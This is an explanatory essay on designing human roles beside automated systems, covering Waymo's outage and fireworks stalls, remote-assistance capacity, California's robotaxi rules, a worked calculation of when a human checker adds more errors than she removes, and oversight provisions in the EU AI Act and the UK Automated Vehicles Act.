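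A power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same question at once. Suppose 70 agents were all free and each took 30 seconds per request. They could answer 140 requests a minute, more than enough on an ordinary evening. If 800 cars stopped at once, the last would wait nearly six minutes, and cars stuck behind it might start sending requests of their own. The calculation of the chance that both pilots would be incapacitated went wrong in a similar way, because one event can affect both of them.

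The confirmation check served as a friction role by slowing the cars down. Waymo introduced it out of caution when it had far fewer cars. Stopping to check takes a single car a few seconds, but in a large fleet it can close a street, especially when robotaxis block one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. The commentary suggests that remote staff may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

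### What Waymo changed, and the Fourth of July

After the power cut, Waymo updated its cars' software to give them information about regional outages, so they would cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures, gave more training to the people who answer its emergency line, and began to sort problems by urgency. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had become better able to add staff during major incidents, but would not give numbers. According to SFCTA, it also declined to state the ratio of remote staff to cars, although Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had given the numbers of both two weeks earlier.

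Waymo therefore relied partly on having its cars ask for help less often. This shortens the queue of requests, and it may be the right choice if the software handles dark junctions as well as the 7,000 crossings suggest. But it also removes a human check on nights when strange situations are most likely.

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in the traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show, and stationary cars trapped the city's shuttle buses. The breakdown shows that preparing for the last emergency was not enough, but not that the December remedy failed, because crowds and flat batteries are different problems from dark signals.

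Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the industry, then asked the state to make companies prove they can cope with large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy their cars (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). Koopman had already argued that regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake might also damage the mobile network that connects the cars to the staff.

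A company could find out how large a fleet its staff can support by replaying the records of the December power cut to them in a simulator and adding cars until the queue grows too long. Zoox already tracks how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more people or transfers work to another centre.

### What emergency services have lost and gained

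A police officer can wave a taxi driver out of the way. To get a robotaxi moved, firefighters can phone the company and ask its remote staff to do it. A deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told the March hearing that firefighters cannot always get through and that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. The city's emergency director complained that her crews had become "default roadside assistance". A courier in Atlanta earned about $11 for closing a robotaxi's door, while San Francisco's firefighters moved stalled cars at public expense. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

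California has tried to give emergency services a substitute for the driver. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules, and the emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. This partly restores the accountability that came from ticketing drivers. Local officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and Automotive Fleet reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

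No city can send an order like that to every human driver, so such orders could leave emergency services better off than before. But a car stuck in gridlock cannot obey one. The 30-second rule covers how soon somebody answers the phone, while a crew in a hurry cares about how soon the car moves. Regulators could require companies to record and publish both times. The fireworks came three days after the emergency provisions took effect, and lawmakers have since proposed another bill on coordination with emergency services.

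The largest benefit of robotaxis to emergency services may be fewer crashes. Waymo says that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or worse, than comparable human drivers would have had. These are the company's own comparisons, but the distance is long and the differences are large. If they are roughly right, ambulances have fewer victims to collect. Crash statistics leave out delays, such as an ambulance spending 40 minutes behind a stalled car, so a city needs figures on those too.

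### When the safety monitor leaves the car

Before a company offers driverless rides, it usually tests its cars with an employee on board who can intervene. California requires tests both with a person behind the wheel and without one. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ordinary cars need at least 50,000 test miles in each phase, along with a "structured safety case" covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

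The mileage alone is weak evidence. If a car completed 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, a statistician could be 95% confident only that it injures someone less than once every 17,000 miles or so, and human drivers do far better than that. The decision must therefore rest mostly on the safety case, which should include what happened whenever the monitor stepped in. Engineers can simulate each intervention to estimate whether the car would have crashed without help. Few interventions are a good sign only if the monitor was paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

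Tesla launched its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor, who had no steering wheel or pedals. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that the company has since reduced the number of monitors, and that some cars still need a monitor or a second vehicle following them. Tesla's letter to Markey describes its remote staff at length but does not mention the monitors or what evidence would justify removing them. A company can proceed gradually by moving a person from the wheel to the passenger seat, then to a following car and finally to a remote centre. But the person can do less at each stage, and passengers may find it hard to know how much protection remains.

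Waymo's experience on freeways shows that the removal of human drivers can be reversed. It began offering driverless freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. In May 2026, after incidents in construction zones, it paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and brought them back gradually from late July. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

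The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways even though Waymo's overall crash record is good. Freeway closures are rare, so mistakes there barely affect that record, but they can endanger any workers in the closed lane. For the DMV to lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo has also begun mapping London with safety drivers, under a British regime that puts legal duties on operators.

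A Minneapolis proposal would permanently require a human behind the wheel of Waymo's cars. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, reports that safety is a large part of the argument but that protecting drivers' jobs is a larger one. If so, the person would be there mainly to fill the seat, and would spend each shift supervising software that seldom fails, which people do badly. The same employee would be more useful as an attendant who closed doors, carried bags, helped passengers out of wheelchairs and checked whether a sleeping passenger was ill. The company would have to pay a wage for either job, and saving that wage is much of the reason for running a taxi without a driver.

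## How to choose a human role on purpose

The Minneapolis proposal for Waymo's cars fixes where a person would sit before anyone has settled what she is there to do. An organisation that wants to choose a role deliberately can start with the old job instead:

1. List everything the worker did, including what no job description mentioned.
2. Mark the functions that nobody supplies once the machine has taken over the main task.
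3. For each of these, choose a person, a machine or nothing.
4. For each person, write down the authority, information, time and skill the role requires.
5. Measure each role by its own standard.

The later steps draw on Crootof and colleagues' advice to lawmakers, which is to be clear about the person's role, consider the context she will work in, and regulate the whole system of people, machines and organisations instead of the person alone.

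### Finding the functions that nobody wrote down

A job description will not list everything a worker does. In *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) used adverts for British civil service jobs to estimate how much of each job AI could do. They warn that adverts may describe the most interesting parts of a job, because they are meant to attract applicants, and that civil service adverts tend to leave out routine administration. An employer who redesigns a job from its advert will overlook the same tasks.

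The people who dealt with the worker often know more about what the job involved. Firefighters, for example, could have told a robotaxi company that they wave taxi drivers out of the way. An employer can also ask workers to note everything they do besides the main task for a few weeks. These notes will miss rare events, such as a passenger collapsing, so the employer should also check old incident reports to see who stepped in. This is easiest to do before the workers leave.

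Automation also creates work that the old job did not include, such as freeing a driverless car when its software gets stuck. These new functions belong on the list too, because somebody will have to perform them.

### A person, a machine or nothing

The Fitts list compares what people and machines do well. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) also considers how uncertain the situation is, building on a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based work, such as keeping an aircraft level, means making constant small corrections towards a known target. Rule-based work means finding and following the right procedure, for example when an engine warning light comes on. Knowledge-based work means making a plan when no procedure fits. Cummings adds expertise, the judgement people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions.

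Machines do best at skill-based and rule-based work when their sensors are reliable and there is little uncertainty. People become more useful as uncertainty rises. In 2009 the captain of a US Airways jet without engine power decided to land on the Hudson River, a decision he could not have reached just by following a procedure. The Airbus A320's computers could calculate the ideal gliding speed, which is hard for a pilot to maintain.

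The right division of work between people and machines changes as machines improve. In 2014 Cummings thought a driverless car would find it extremely difficult to follow a police officer's hand signals, because computer vision was immature. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, so an organisation needs to repeat this step when it changes its machines. Her test also concerns only how well the work gets done, so it cannot settle who should tell a patient that he is dying.

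A person can also contribute before or after the machine acts, when there is time to think. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which works too quickly for anyone to intervene. Someone can decide beforehand how sensitive it should be, and someone else can read the logs each day and change the settings for the next.

An organisation can reasonably decide not to replace a function that was worth less than the replacement would cost. It should then record who loses by this decision and consult them, since the people who save the money are often not the people who relied on the function. Crootof and colleagues add that using a person may be an expensive way to reach a goal that regulators could pursue through risk assessments, performance standards or audits.

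### What each role requires

Different roles need different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but does not need the power to change it. A bank clerk can honestly explain a refused loan that she cannot reverse if she can see which facts counted against the customer. Without that information, she could only guess at the reasons, even if she had the power to reverse the refusal.

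| Role | What the person needs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | Power to change the result, and time to examine the case | Errors removed, minus errors added |
| **Resilience** | Practice, a clear view of what the machine is doing, and time to take over | How quickly and safely she regains control in surprise tests |
| **Interface** | Time with users, and the skill to explain results plainly | Whether users understand the result and act on it |
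| **Justificatory** | Insight into the reasons for a decision | Whether her explanation is accurate and helps people contest the decision |
| **Dignitary** | Time, and freedom to listen and respond | Whether the people affected feel respected |
| **Accountability** | Control over the outcome, in proportion to the blame | Whether penalties fall on those who could have prevented the harm |
| **Friction** | Authority to hold up the process | Harm prevented, compared with the delay |

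A warm body role needs little more than a wage, and its success is measured by the number of jobs it preserves. A stand-in role could be measured only by how reassured the public feels. An organisation that would be embarrassed to publish that figure should not create the role.

One person may fill several roles, and doing one of them well can make the person look bad at another. A doctor who spends 20 minutes explaining a result will read fewer tests that day, and a hospital that counts only tests read would conclude that she is slow.

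Organisations may prefer to leave a role vague. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a company with automated trucks should have to state whether the driver is there to correct errors, keep a job or absorb liability. They suspect that few companies would admit to the last, a role that even a powerless person can fill. Regulators could offer lighter scrutiny to companies that define a role well, and fine those that refuse to define it or misdescribe it. Stating the role also lets people consider alternatives. If a union defends a job by saying that the worker catches errors, a regulator could ask whether a more accurate machine would catch more.

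### Powers to stop, choose or steer

An employer also has to decide how much the person's answers can affect the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. In "trivial monitoring", the planner proposes one route and the driver can only accept or reject it. In "endpoint action", it offers several routes and she picks one. In "involved interaction", she and the planner work out the journey together, from when to leave to how many stops to make.

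The definitions come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can calculate. In them, the person is an "oracle" that the machine may consult. A consultation counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different results. An employer can test any approval screen by asking what would happen if the person gave a different answer. If the person's answer can do nothing except stop the process, that person is a monitor, whatever their job title.

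In a resilience role, the power to stop the machine is enough only where stopping is safe. A robotaxi can usually pull over, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. Stopping takes less skill than correcting, because the person only needs to recognise that something is wrong. A nurse who cannot read a photograph of the retina could still halt an eye test when she sees that the photograph is attached to the wrong patient's record.

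Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because each question shows the person something about what the machine is doing. But when a person and a machine take many turns, it is harder to establish whose contribution caused any harm. They derive this trade-off from theory, not experiments.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for temporary interventions after which the automation can resume. If a car is parking itself as a group of small children approaches, the driver might pause it until they have passed. If it is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver might steer for a moment, or tell it to keep further from this one obstacle. The change then expires by itself, and the car makes this clear. Drivers would then be less likely to lose track of what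 the car is doing, which happened to some Tesla drivers.

A person whose role is to intervene must be able to see the relevant part of the process and what she can do about it, and to start, end and undo an intervention easily. Herrmann adds that if people routinely have to intervene in a system, it needs to be replaced or reconfigured.

Intervening can also show people how reliable the machine is. In one example, software warns that a factory pump is about to fail. The operator gets a spare ready, deliberately ignores the warning, and waits to see whether the pump fails. This test is sensible for a pump with a spare, but it should not be done with a patient.

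A person in a well-chosen role can still fail for reasons outside her control. Chiodo and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. A manager investigating a missed error could check all five before disciplining anyone. If an employee had too little time to react, for example, the fault is in the workflow, even though the employee looks slow.

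### When a checker adds more errors than she removes

People who correct a machine also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker reviews all 10,000 of a machine's outputs, catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs.

If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. The checker catches 120 and misses 80. She also introduces errors into 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs, which leaves 178 errors in total. Checking removes a net 22 errors, or about one for every 455 outputs she examines.

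Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it is wrong only 1% of the time, making 100 errors. The checker, as skilled as before, catches 60 of them and misses 40. But she also spoils 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so her checking raises the total number of errors from 100 to 139.

The break-even point is the error rate at which she removes as many errors as she adds. Call the machine's error rate e, the share of errors she catches c, and the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides f. She removes errors at a rate of c × e and adds them at a rate of f × (1 − e). Setting the two equal gives:

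e = f / (c + f)

With these numbers, e is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. If the machine is wrong less often than that, it does better without her.

This result depends on how many of the machine's errors she catches. If she catches only 40%, the break-even rate rises to about 2.4%, and even the machine that is wrong 2% of the time does better alone, with 200 errors against 218 with her review. Her catch rate could plausibly fall that far, because people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails.

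The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the break-even rate drops to about 0.17%, and the checker is worth having at either error rate. For example, a false all-clear in eye screening may lead to a patient losing her sight, whereas an unnecessary referral takes up an afternoon. An organisation should agree on how much worse one error is than the other before deciding whether to employ a checker.

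Another solution is to give the checker fewer outputs. Suppose the machine that is wrong 1% of the time gives each of its 10,000 outputs a confidence score, and 50 of its 100 errors are among the 1,000 outputs with the lowest scores. If the checker sees only those 1,000, she catches 30 of the 50 errors and spoils about 10 correct outputs, which leaves roughly 80 errors in total. There would be 100 errors with no checker and 139 if she checked everything, which would also be ten times the work. However, nobody checks the 50 errors that have higher confidence scores.

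A count of overrides would not reveal any of this. When the machine is wrong 1% of the time and she checks everything, she makes 159 overrides and may look diligent, but 99 of them are wrong. As with signed ECGs, independent experts would have to judge a sample of the outputs, including some she did not override.

### What experiments find when people work with AI

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was modest, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

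The results behind the average varied in a way that fits the checker calculation. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The type of task mattered too. On decision tasks, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, though few experiments covered creative work.

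The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most involved older AI. Newer results are mixed. GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it when diagnosing written cases, while the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than pairs of radiologists found without it. The Swedish trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists did better than the software would have done by itself.

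If a person's role is to correct an automated system's errors, it is fair to test whether the two together are more accurate than the better of them alone. That is the wrong test for someone whose job is to explain the result or treat a patient kindly, because accuracy doesn't measure how well they do either.

### Restricting what an overseer can choose

If people change correct outputs into wrong ones, a designer might remove the options that the software considers unsafe. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy and people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

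The software greyed out some of the actions, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about who was responsible.

People given a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they knew less about the situation and had less influence on the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants in all groups could reject every action, but they rarely did, probably because doing so would not have saved the drone.

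The single-option group was also the only one to decide more accurately. Cutting the choice from six options to two made no measurable difference to accuracy, which is surprising because even random guessing should work better with two. The people in the single-option group had nothing left to decide, and the software had supplied all the improvement. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether laws should require human oversight in a design like this.

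The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The participants were also novices, and no real drone crashed. The paper's summary reports no change in how people judged the AI itself, but its results report a difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Judgements of the developer did not change, so people did not hold the developer more responsible when the overseer felt less responsible.

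A company may be right to leave its operators only one option if the software is very accurate. It should then name someone else to answer for failures, such as the manager who approved the filter. Otherwise the operator is likely to become a moral crumple zone. Keeping a useless second option on the screen would not make her responsible, although it might make her feel that way.

### The work that redesigned jobs tend to contain

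An employer who does not choose roles deliberately may end up with staff who mainly check the system's work. The 2025 version of the study by Ledingham and colleagues had a more encouraging result. It used a language model to remove the tasks that AI could do from civil service jobs and give the freed time to the remaining tasks. Around a quarter of the new tasks involved strategic leadership, and many others involved solving complex problems or dealing with people outside the team.

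A version from August 2026 used a different method, and its results were less encouraging. A language model redesigned 10,000 roles, and 66% of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output. Quality control and similar work rose from 8.7% to 14.5% of the working week. Where the changes freed time, the model filled it mostly with routine reports and monitoring, much of which AI could also do.

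The researchers then told the model that any extra work must be something AI could not already do well. Tasks involving direct contact, such as coaching or helping people who come to court, rose from about 23% to 44% of the extra work. But extra work took up only about 3% of working time, so the jobs hardly changed. The researchers scored how much of each role AI could do, from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.456 before the redesign to 0.444 with the instruction, compared with 0.447 without it.

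Nobody has carried out these redesigns, and no manager has reviewed them. One language model suggested them from the same incomplete job adverts, and another scored them. The tendency to turn a worker into a checker is still worth guarding against, because employers may ask a similar model for advice. Listing the old job's functions first would give the model more information than the tasks in an advert.

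The researchers also had the model remove one post from each of 80 teams. It always chose a junior or mid-level post. Ledingham and colleagues note that cutting junior jobs may erode the experience people need to oversee AI. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about automated plants.

### Rules for trains, reactors and medical devices

A person can have the right role and powers and still fail if her screen is confusing or her employer punishes her for speaking up. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend regulating the whole system, and describe three American examples.

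The railway regulator writes the most detailed rules, which cover positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her early enough to act, and tell her what the automation is doing and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information belongs in the centre of her view. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. For example, a company that assumed its checker would catch 60% of errors could discover that she caught 40%.

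Since the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator has required certain applicants for reactor permits to design control rooms according to the latest research on how people work with machines. The details are in its separate design guidelines, which run to 563 pages and cover alarms, displays and workstations.

The FDA gives manufacturers of medical devices more freedom. Makers of some devices, such as chest compression machines, must show by testing that the intended users can operate them effectively. In its guidance, the agency tells designers to consider poor light, noise and the vibration of a moving vehicle, but it does not prescribe colours or positions on a screen, presumably because the users and places vary more than they do on a train.

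All three approaches are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that these approaches may not be justified when failure is less dangerous. They present the rules as successful models but give no accident figures from before and after the rules took effect.

Circumstances can also stop people from using a power they formally have. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. The company that makes it says the score does not replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks prosecution, so she has good reason not to overrule the score, even though the algorithm has reportedly flagged cancer patients. The authority given in step 4 of the procedure should therefore include protection from punishment for using it.

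Crootof and colleagues apply their three recommendations to police use of facial recognition. Suppose a regulator fears false arrests and wants a person to check each match. The checker's role is mainly corrective, and she should look out especially for errors affecting women and people of colour, whom such systems misidentify more often. The regulator would also consider the context, including the law on searches and the history of police surveillance of Black communities. A checker would probably do nothing to make the police more accountable for that surveillance. To give her a chance of success, the regulator could set a minimum accuracy for the software, train her, protect her job if she reports problems, and audit the results. Applying the recommendations does not settle whether the police should use the software at all.

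### Two laws that require people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

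Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it gave the overseer more to do without making anyone responsible for the whole arrangement. The developer had to make oversight possible, but the organisation using the system only had to follow the instructions. Article 26 of the final Act goes further by requiring that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must therefore address much of step 4, although the Act does not say how long an overseer may work without a break or how many errors she should catch.

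The Act also mostly leaves open which role the person fills. One exception is systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration or border control. This role is plainly corrective, and both people are gates in Baum and Laux's sense.

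The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Organisations could use the extra time to measure how well their overseers perform.

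The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for self-driving vehicles to named roles. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who may have to take over. While the car drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems.

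The Act also sets out when responsibility changes hands. The car must signal the user-in-charge to take over and give her adequate time to prepare before she can lose her immunity. How fair this is will depend on how much time regulators accept as adequate, since some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took far longer than others to resume control. A car that needs constant supervision cannot qualify as self-driving, and Britain can make it an offence to market such a car with terms reserved for vehicles that do qualify. This is directly relevant to a name like Full Self-Driving.

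The British approach makes it much easier to find out who is responsible for a failure. It would be difficult to copy in the EU's law, which covers both job applications and police cameras and cannot name a role for each use. Article 14 leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety legislation, so the two laws rarely overlap. Much of the British Act still depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

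Naming roles for driving does not ensure that anyone does the rest of a taxi driver's job. The Act partly addresses this by requiring companies with permits for automated passenger services to publish reports on what they do to meet the needs of older and disabled passengers and to keep passengers safe. Companies do not have to provide an attendant, but the reporting requirement makes these functions harder to drop.
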